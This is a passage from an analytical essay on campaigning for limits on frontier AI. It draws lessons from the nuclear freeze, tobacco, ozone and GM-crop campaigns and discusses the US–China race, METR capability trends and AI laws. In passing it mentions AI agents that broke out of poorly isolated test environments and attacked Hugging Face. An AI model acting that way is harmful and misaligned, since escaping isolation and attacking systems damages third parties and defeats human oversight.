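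Companies have made conditional pledges before. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. But conditions can also weaken safety commitments. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country did. That was an interview answer rather than company policy, but campaigners could ask him to put it in writing.

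If four developers each promise to stop once the other three have stopped, all four can keep their word and carry on forever, because nobody has to go first. Their pledge needs a trigger that doesn't depend on someone else stopping, such as a common date 30 days after the fourth company signs. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule. It took effect only once at least 55 countries, including enough of the large industrial polluters, had ratified it.

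The companies would also have to agree on what counts as stopping and who may inspect their data centres to confirm it. They may need the government's permission as well, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Getting all the relevant rivals to take part would also be difficult, particularly if they included Chinese companies.

A company could sign a vague version of this pledge without giving anything up if it expected the condition never to be met. Campaigners should therefore ask for details from the start, including which companies must join, what training has to stop, who inspects, and on what date.

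## National security and the race with China

Even if every American developer agreed to stop training more capable models, Chinese developers could continue. Opponents of AI regulation therefore often argue that any limit at home helps China. Cigarette companies could not make this argument, because nobody thought that limiting smoking in America would strengthen a rival country. Supporters of nuclear weapons could, and the campaign for a nuclear freeze had to confront it in the 1980s.

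### How a race protects an industry

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the argument doesn't always succeed.

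The race with China helps companies because a developer that dislikes a safety test only has to show that the test takes time, even if the test is useful. The developer's critics have to defend their loyalty as well as their proposal. Decisions also move towards officials who work with secret information and rarely face voters. In April 1982 Reagan said he sympathised with people who feared nuclear war, but opposed a freeze because only he had "all the facts necessary" to reduce the danger. Citizens can't check a classified estimate of what China is building in the way that they can read a study of lung cancer.

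*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, suggests that the race with China may be a convenient excuse for American companies that want to avoid strict rules. That may be true, but warnings about the race could still be correct even if these companies benefit from them.

### The case for racing

Advanced AI may help a country break into its enemies' computers, design weapons and plan military operations. If China gained a large lead, the United States and its allies might be unable to resist its demands, and a government that censors and watches its own citizens could impose its rules on everyone else. China wouldn't have to slow down if the United States did, and outsiders can't easily see what China is training in its data centres. Someone can believe all this and still wish both countries would slow down.

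The table gives each country a score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But if the United States expects China to race, it does better by racing too (2 instead of 1), and China faces the same choice. With these scores, the United States does better on average by holding back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections and treaties can raise that probability.

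So far the table leaves out the danger that racing itself creates. There are two ways to add it:

| Danger from racing | Chance of Chinese restraint above which the US should hold back |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Each country that races costs both countries half a point | 25% |
| Each country that races costs both countries one point | 0% |
| Both countries lose two points if either of them races | 25% |

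If each racing country adds enough danger of its own, the United States is no worse off stopping alone. In the last row, however, one country's racing is enough to endanger both, so the United States gains no safety by stopping while China continues. In that case, the shared danger makes an agreement more valuable but doesn't justify stopping alone. A campaigner who says "nobody wins" an AI race still has to explain how to get the other side to stop.

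Some people would also change the values in the first table. If a country values winning alone at 5, which is more than it values mutual restraint, it should race whatever the other country does. Whether leaders see AI this way depends on how long they expect a lead to last and whether they think the winner could control the AI it built.

Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, it is a poor reason to give up safety rules. But a country only months ahead could also lose its lead during a short pause, so the same figure will worry people who want to race. Abiri's other two points are a better reply to them. He argues that well-designed rules may not slow developers much, and that dangerous capabilities spread to enemies too.

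Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. In the model, investing in safety sometimes increases the risk, because developers then release less mature systems sooner. Safety research is therefore not a complete substitute for slowing the race.

### The proposal to freeze both arsenals

Randall Forsberg was working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm when she learned why talks on banning all nuclear tests had failed. The Americans had insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets on three. She wondered why they hadn't compromised on five.

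By 1979 Forsberg was a defence researcher, and American peace groups were asking their own government to stop making nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how she urged them to ask the Soviet Union to stop too, because most Americans would then agree. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. It asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons "immediately and jointly", as *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* quotes it. Neither side would have to give up weapons it already had. Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither country would be stuck behind the other.

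She was asking for the top-left box in the first table and ruling out the one the freeze's opponents feared. Cortright (2022) argues in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that a mutual freeze couldn't be dismissed as unilateral or pro-Soviet, although the White House later tried to do so.

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. Supporters in western Massachusetts didn't wait. Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, helped put a nuclear freeze proposal on the local ballot in 1980, and other places followed.

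| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballot in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 towns in favour |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| June 1982 | March in New York | 750,000 to a million people |
| Autumn 1982 | Ballots in ten states | Nine in favour, Arizona against |
| May 1983 | House resolution | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| Autumn 1983 | Senate resolution | Defeated |
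| November 1984 | Presidential election | Reagan won 49 states |

About a third of American voters could vote on the nuclear freeze in 1982. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that in Massachusetts it had won in 30 of the 33 communities that also chose Reagan, so it appealed to some of his supporters. But California passed it by only 52% to 48%, after television advertisements warned that nobody could verify a freeze and that the Soviets wouldn't honour one. The result suggests that some of the freeze's support in national polls weakened when opponents campaigned against it.

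### Reagan's charge of foreign influence

Reagan's advisers set up a group to oppose the nuclear freeze and sent officials around the country to speak against it. They also tried to divide its supporters. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) describes how the advisers used the issues of abortion and school prayer to draw religious conservatives away from the secular activists who ran the campaign.

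In October 1982 Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the nuclear freeze. On 11 November he told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement and that there was "plenty of evidence". When they challenged him, he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the movement. The FBI's report, released in March 1983, confirmed this, but Reagan kept repeating the charge.

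The accusation had a small basis in fact. Moscow did try to use Western peace movements, mainly hoping to stop new American missiles in Europe, as Peterson points out. But a foreign government can welcome a campaign, and even try to influence it, without having started it.

Support for the nuclear freeze barely moved after Reagan's claims. It averaged 72% across five polls in 1983, almost the same as across six polls in 1982. The demand that both the United States and the Soviet Union stop building nuclear weapons probably helped, and so did the prompt denial from a committee chairman with access to secret information. The claims may still have scared off some donors or politicians, which a poll of voters wouldn't detect.

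AI campaigners should expect similar accusations. A group with foreign funders that pressures only American companies would be an easy target. Groups can prepare by publishing who funds them, asking for limits on Chinese developers whenever they ask for limits on American ones, and getting to know legislators who see intelligence reports. These steps won't stop a president from making the accusation, but they give reporters something to check it against.

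### From the House vote to the 1984 election

The House resolution was much weaker than Forsberg's proposal because it was not binding and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Later that month Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads, evidently with votes from many members who had supported the freeze.

In March 1983, while the House was still debating, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Maar argues that the plan took away the movement's moral advantage, since Reagan could now say that he too wanted to end the nuclear threat. Reagan had also begun to speak more gently about the Soviet Union by 1984, the year after *The Day After* aired.

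All the major Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, including Walter Mondale, who won the nomination and then lost every state but one to Reagan. The freeze had previously won in towns that voted for Reagan, but now it looked like the losing party's policy. Kehler came to regret allying with politicians who had used the freeze mainly to express their dislike of Reagan. In his later book on the movement, Maar says the election did the movement "irreparable damage". Cortright thinks this is overstated, because membership of other peace groups kept growing. Campaigners also helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and Congress later stopped funding nuclear tests.

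The freeze itself never happened, but a 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and a 1991 treaty reduced their long-range weapons. The two arsenals eventually shrank by more than 80%.

### Who deserves credit for the treaties

In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes the first President Bush saying in 1992 that his side had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and chosen "peace through strength". Maar's research in White House files shows that the Reagan administration did not ignore the movement. Advisers watched it closely, and one urged the administration to adopt the word "freeze" itself to win over some of the movement's supporters. Maar concludes that the threat of losing votes pushed Reagan towards serious negotiations.

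Garrison Lovely, who wrote The Nation's article on the freeze, goes further and argues that Reagan's change of policy gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev enough political room at home to pursue disarmament. Wittner adds that Gorbachev met leaders of the peace movement and said his thinking had absorbed their demands. Lovely has a stake in this history, though, as he writes in *Sam Altman would hate it my book* that studying the freeze helped convince him that stopping AI is "ambitious, but eminently achievable".

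Other historians give the movement less credit. Luke Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, which makes a case similar to Lovely's, objects that Reagan rejected what the freeze movement asked for. Reagan wanted to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, and he put hundreds of new ones in Western Europe, which he later traded for the removal of the Soviet ones. A freeze would have left the Soviet missiles in place and kept the American ones out. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons before the movement began. In 1945, as an actor, he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them.

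In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), the historian Melvyn Leffler gives Gorbachev most of the credit for ending the Cold War and calls Reagan his "minor, yet indispensable partner". Leffler thinks that Reagan's wish to talk and his ability to win Gorbachev's trust mattered more than the weapons he built. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and Gorbachev wanted to reform it. Gorbachev later said that Reagan's proposed missile shield hadn't frightened him, because his experts thought it would never work. According to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Reagan's hard line had strengthened the hardliners in Moscow. Former Soviet officials have a reason to deny that America forced them to give way, and Leffler admits that others said the opposite.

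The American nuclear freeze movement was strongest in 1982 and 1983, but the arms talks failed and the Soviets walked out. The breakthroughs came after Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the movement was already fading. So public pressure in one country wasn't enough without a willing partner in the other. It is harder to know whether that pressure was necessary, because Reagan might have negotiated with Gorbachev anyway.

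The best evidence of the movement's influence is in Reagan's language, his hurry to show progress and the votes in Congress. This fits Harrison's rough estimates that protest had more influence on Reagan's shift than on the treaties that followed. An AI campaign might similarly get American officials to negotiate, but it would have much less control over who they negotiated with.

### What the freeze had that AI campaigners lack

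- **Decades of peace organising.** Groups from earlier campaigns supplied staff, speakers and members. All the major religious bodies except the fundamentalists backed the freeze, as did more than 370 city councils. Most AI safety groups are only a few years old.
- **Known effects.** Doctors could describe what a bomb would do to a particular city, because two cities had already suffered it. AI experts still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely and how it would happen.
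- **Two governments in control.** Washington and Moscow owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so two signatures could stop most of the race. Private companies build frontier AI, and governments would have to make them comply.
- **Weapons that could be counted.** Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines. They can find a large data centre too, but not see whether it is training a dangerous model or running an online shop.

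The nuclear freeze also relied on rough equality between the two sides. Even then, Reagan claimed that the Soviets had a "margin of superiority" that a freeze would preserve. A freeze on AI would raise the same dispute in reverse, since China is behind in the most advanced chips and might see it as a way to keep America ahead. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. They think a comparable deal on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

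### What AI campaigners may have that the freeze lacked

- **Makers who admit the danger.** More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies have asked for help to make a slowdown possible. Missile manufacturers didn't do anything similar.
- **A danger that doesn't respect borders.** A nuclear missile threatens the country it is aimed at. An AI system that escaped human control could harm its own makers first, so each government has a selfish reason to be careful with its own systems. That reason works only if leaders believe in the danger.
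- **A public that is already suspicious.** Many Americans in 1982 feared nuclear war but thought their own weapons protected them. Most Americans are now wary of AI itself.
- **A narrow supply chain.** Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", under which countries would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that refused to join. But America already uses chip controls to hold China back, so Beijing may not trust the same controls as a tool of peace.

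### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The US administration hasn't given up the race. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". In September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Axios reported that month that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, a more extreme version of Reagan's claim to have all the facts.

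But the same administration is talking to China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, with another exchange due by November. These arrangements did not limit what either country's companies may train. Earlier contacts had also produced little. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no means of enforcement, but it showed that the two governments could agree on a danger they both wanted to avoid.

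An incident channel is a sensible place to start, because a country can report that a system has escaped without explaining how it built the system. Closer cooperation would be harder. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. The study found that sharing complex technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. American and Chinese engineers would face the same problem if they tried to help each other secure their most capable models.

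China's record on climate change is somewhat encouraging. It refused binding targets for years and helped wreck the Copenhagen summit of 2009, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. *Notes from the other existential risk* concludes that campaigners gave up on China too early, while acknowledging that it is still by far the largest emitter. The comparison is imperfect because China could sell solar panels and use them to import less fuel, whereas a limit on AI would require it to give something up. China is more likely to accept such a limit if it fears losing control of its own systems.

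American voters seem to care less about winning the AI race than their government does. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign enemies, which made it easier to choose. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, but about as many thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries.

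Many people evidently want both safety and a lead over China, as voters in the 1980s wanted both a nuclear freeze and a strong defence. September's Quinnipiac poll found a large majority for safety rules, but it doesn't show which they would give up, because the question mentioned slower development but not China. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept a limit if China accepted it too, then if China might cheat, and then if China refused. The answers would show campaigners how much of their support depends on an agreement.

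In 2025 politicians and companies mostly cited the race as a reason for fewer rules. The White House Accord suggests the administration now accepts some safety measures as long as they are voluntary and don't slow the country down. Under Amodei's plan for speed limits, which starts with companies in democratic countries, a lead over China is valuable partly because it gives more time for safety.

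The race argument is changing form more than it is weakening. The new form is still useful to campaigners, because they can ask anyone who says a lead gives time for safety how much of that lead they would give up, and for which safety measures. The US–China dialogue could also test the argument, which will have weakened somewhat if the two governments agree on a limit that slows them both and let each other check it.

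## Slow movements and fast technical change

Most of the movements that AI campaigners copy needed decades to achieve their goals. The United States and China would need years to negotiate a limit on AI that each could verify the other was following, and AI would keep improving during the negotiations.

### How long the older campaigns took

| Campaign | Strong evidence of harm | First binding rule | Major change |
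|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (US) | 1950: studies link smoking to lung cancer | 1966: warnings on packets | 1998: settlement with the states |
| Climate | 1979: first World Climate Conference | 2005: Kyoto Protocol takes effect | Not yet: global fossil fuel emissions were still rising in 2024 |
| Cage-free eggs (US) | 1965: a British government inquiry condemns close confinement | 2015: California's first law on hen cages takes effect | 2026: nearly half of hens are cage-free |

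The length of these gaps depends on the starting date. Warnings on cigarette packets came only two years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, though the tobacco settlement took thirty-four. Europe acted sooner than America on hens, banning barren cages from 2012. But on any sensible choice of dates, the major change in each of these campaigns took more than a decade.

Gathering evidence took up much of the time in tobacco control. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so researchers had to wait for smokers to fall ill. The first influential study of second-hand smoke, which followed Japanese women married to smokers, came out in 1981. The Surgeon General didn't declare second-hand smoke a cause of disease until 1986. Political obstacles added more years. According to Faunalytics, tobacco companies used state laws to override stricter local ones. Campaigners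 learned to take their bills to health and environment committees instead of agriculture committees, which were closer to the industry.

Recruiting is also slow, because people mostly join a movement through someone they know. Da Rui and Fournes cite a study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising.

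Finally, campaigners had to wait for new generations and new officials to replace the old ones. Most smokers start as teenagers, so smoking fell partly because each new generation took it up less. Only about a third of US senators face election every two years, so a two-year campaign has to persuade mostly the same senators it started with.

AI campaigners can skip some of this because the public is already wary and developers admit the danger. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, just over three years after the release of ChatGPT, which is quick compared with the cases in the table. But the law mostly requires companies to disclose information, so it is more like the 1966 cigarette warnings than the 1998 tobacco settlement.

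### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives AI agents the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon will fail about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it may spend only minutes on each.

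METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) revised this to about 6.5 months (196.5 days) since 2019 and 4.3 months (130.8 days) since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, but it hasn't slowed yet. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

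The newest values are the least reliable. In February, METR (2026) reported that the best models had nearly exhausted even its expanded set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) discussed a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and in May it warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR added longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming harder.

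Part of the difficulty is that METR has to know how long people take to do each task. Some tasks have only a few human attempts, and on others no person succeeded, so METR estimated the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

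Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

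A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work, since a computer can check the answers to most of them. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside AI companies show far shorter horizons than METR's chart.

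OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on the level of AI capability. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than a working week. But the figures also show rapid progress. In March the agents completed 23% of those tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

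### Nine doublings or five

Forsberg published her proposal for a nuclear freeze in April 1980, and the House passed a weaker version in May 1983. Three years is quick for a national campaign, and the weapons didn't change much in that time. Three years of AI progress look very different:

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | About 5 | About 32 hours, most of a working week |
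| Four months | 9 | 512 hours, about three months of full-time work |

By this arithmetic, the technology a campaign wants to regulate may change substantially before the vote. A bill written for systems that need supervision every hour could reach the floor when systems can work alone for weeks, and its drafters should plan for that.

Measurements of AI time horizons don't give the date of a catastrophe, because nobody knows of a time horizon at which AI becomes dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because their computers were badly isolated and they were trying to understand a test. A more capable system with better isolation might not have attacked. The danger also depends on whether systems acquire judgement as quickly as they learn to solve checkable tasks.

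The trend can't continue indefinitely either. If a 40-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would exceed the age of the universe in about fourteen years. Campaigners can reasonably use the trend to plan for the next year or two, but not for a period as long as the fight over tobacco.

### Three times restraint came quickly

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that this work might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health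 issued in 1976.

The pause came quickly because the scientists who would have to stop had asked for it themselves. They worked in a small number of laboratories, nobody was selling a product yet, and the institutes could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored the rules. The scientists also expected to lose only months of work. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months. It had tens of thousands of signatures but none of these advantages, and no leading developer stopped.

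European activists had questioned genetically modified crops since the 1980s with little effect. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first modified crops arrived the same year, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly involved modified crops, but both made people distrust what scientists and officials were doing with food and animals. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed modified ingredients, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals.

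Shoppers gave up almost nothing, since the crops offered them little benefit. The law also favoured the opponents. Nobody could sell a new crop in Europe until governments approved it, so the campaign won as soon as the approvals stopped. An American AI developer doesn't need approval to train a model, so it can carry on while Congress is deadlocked.

Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on this case, surveyed six historians, and concluded in 2023 that protests could help bring about an American pause on AI, but that this would be hard in the short run, mainly because no party in power supported one. Harrison found no marches of tens of thousands against the crops in the late 1990s, and took this as evidence that small protests can work. Harrison advised AI campaigners to accuse named companies of an injustice instead of quoting probabilities of extinction, to work with artists, to prepare for events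 that alarm the public, and to avoid sabotage.

Campaigners are less short of allies now that Sanders and Casar have a bill to ban AI that people can't control, but the two don't run the government. The comparison also makes the campaigners' task look easier than it is, because European countries could turn against the crops one at a time and each keep them out of its own fields, while a country that bans dangerous AI at home is still exposed to systems built elsewhere.

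**Ozone protection.** In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments signed an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987, little more than two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

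Few companies made CFCs, and spray cans had cheap alternatives. Countries also had a selfish reason to act, because thinner ozone would give their own citizens skin cancer. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak, requiring only that rich countries halve their CFC use by the end of the century. But members could tighten the cuts on listed chemicals by a vote, without each country having to ratify a new treaty, and by 1992 they had agreed to end nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996. This voting rule may be the most useful feature of any of these cases for AI.

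### Laws that age before they take effect

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Duties on general-purpose or frontier models begin | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 52 months |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

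California's law took nearly two years to take effect, counting from the introduction of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting only from the bill that passed makes the state look faster than it was. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, took 22 months from introduction to taking effect. The legislature passed it in three months, the governor then negotiated changes, and most of the remaining time was a delay before the effective date. At four months per doubling, 22 months is more than five doublings. Audit requirements like those in Illinois's law need extra preparation, because somebody has to train auditors and decide what they should check.

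AI can change while a law to regulate it is still being negotiated, as happened with the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, with rules that depended on what an AI system was for. A chatbot can be used for almost anything, so legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations.

That chapter presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training ends. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways.

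A fixed training compute threshold covers more models over time. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 floating-point operations in late 2023, probably only one or two models had passed it. By mid-2025 more than 30 had, and many were no longer near the frontier.

Second, the threshold can miss models that it was meant to cover. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. By one estimate, the amount needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. A company can also improve a finished model by letting it use more computing power on each answer, which doesn't count towards the training total.

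Legislators can deal with this much as the Montreal Protocol did. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act. California requires a state agency to recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature still has to adopt them. A campaigner with limited influence over a bill might do better to push for a regulator's power to update the threshold than for a lower threshold.

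### Two years, ten years or unknown

Some forecasters think there is very little time. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's help with the research explained about 80% of the acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

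The report still changed minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who moved his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or has no fallback in case progress takes longer.

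If the window is two years, campaigners have to work mostly with people and organisations already in place. They can brief current legislators, finish draft bills, and approach churches, unions and professional bodies whose members already trust one another. A new mass movement would probably form too late. Da Rui and Fournes hope to reach critical mass in two to three years, which is ambitious for a group whose largest protest drew about 300 people. Even if they succeed, the movement might be ready only as the window closes.

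If campaigners had ten years, slower work would be worthwhile. They could help create a profession of independent AI auditors, support young officials who will later run agencies, and build local groups that outlast their founders. PauseAI's German branch already checks that a local group could survive the loss of its leader. Some things would still be worth doing early because, as Da Rui and Fournes point out, governments are building AI into public services and defence, and the companies supplying it will become harder to restrain.

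A short-timeline forecast doesn't automatically rule out slow work when the length of the window is unknown. Suppose a lobbying effort takes one year and has a 5% chance of winning a useful law, while a movement takes five years and has a 20% chance of winning an equally useful one. If a group can do only one, the movement is better as long as the chance of having at least five years is above 25%. So someone who thinks the window will probably close before then could still choose the movement. But if there is a 90% chance that it closes within two years, lobbying is clearly better. The numbers are invented, but anyone who says there is no time to build a movement is making assumptions about the same quantities.

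Campaigners should be wary of publicly predicting the year the danger will arrive. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines occurred, but not on that scale, and opponents of environmentalism quoted him for decades. A safer argument starts from how long laws take. If a bill needs about two years to take effect, a legislator who wants protection in place by 2029 has to introduce it by 2027, even if nobody can say when it will be needed.

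## Money without a mass membership

A campaign that is short of time can raise money much faster than it can recruit people, and AI safety advocates have mostly raised money. Public First, a political network that wants stricter AI rules, says it put more than $63 million into the American elections of November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. By contrast, the London march in February drew about 300 people.

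### What members add

In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that a movement's strength depends more on the money, labour and other resources it can gather than on grievances, which plenty of people have at any time. They were challenging the idea that movements begin when people become angry enough. Their theory of resource mobilisation separates adherents, who agree with a movement, from constituents, who give it resources. Some constituents don't expect to gain personally from a victory, and a few rich ones can pay for a whole organisation. McCarthy and Zald had earlier described groups with full-time staff, outside funding and a membership that existed mainly on paper.

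Other researchers thought McCarthy and Zald's theory gave donors too much credit. Doug McAdam found that outside money for the American civil rights movement rose mainly after Black Southerners had begun protesting in large numbers, so the donors were following the movement. In McCarthy and Zald's terms, AI regulation now has many adherents, who support the goal, but few constituents, who contribute resources such as time or money.

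Members provide votes in many places, which donors can't. Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, so a campaign needs senators from at least 30 states. A group with a million American members would have about 2,300 in an average House district. The London march had 300 people, fewer than one for every two members of Parliament. Members also work unpaid and can carry on when a grant ends. Some are already known locally as nurses, pastors or employers, and a legislator finds them harder to dismiss than an advertisement. Because joining takes time, a large membership is also evidence that people care.

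A small membership is worth much less to a movement than money. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment in which a liberal group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request described the members as donors as when it called them constituents. A membership probably can't compete with money until it is large enough to threaten a politician's seat.

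### Why the 2009–10 climate bill failed

In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Senate leaders gave up on the bill a year later without a vote. In her 2013 report *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy behind the bill for its failure.

Large environmental groups had negotiated the outline of the climate bill with companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy, expecting business support to bring in moderate Republicans. But conservative groups and media had been turning Republican voters against climate policy for several years. By 2010, Republicans who compromised risked losing their primaries to candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. Environmental groups had long mailing lists but few local organisations that could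 pressure senators in their home states. The bill was also hard to explain and offered households few noticeable benefits.

Skocpol compared this with health reform, which passed in March 2010. Unions and community groups had built a coalition that had organisers in most states and kept pressing Democrats when the bill was in trouble. She advised climate campaigners to build similar networks and to campaign for the money from permits to be returned to citizens as a dividend.

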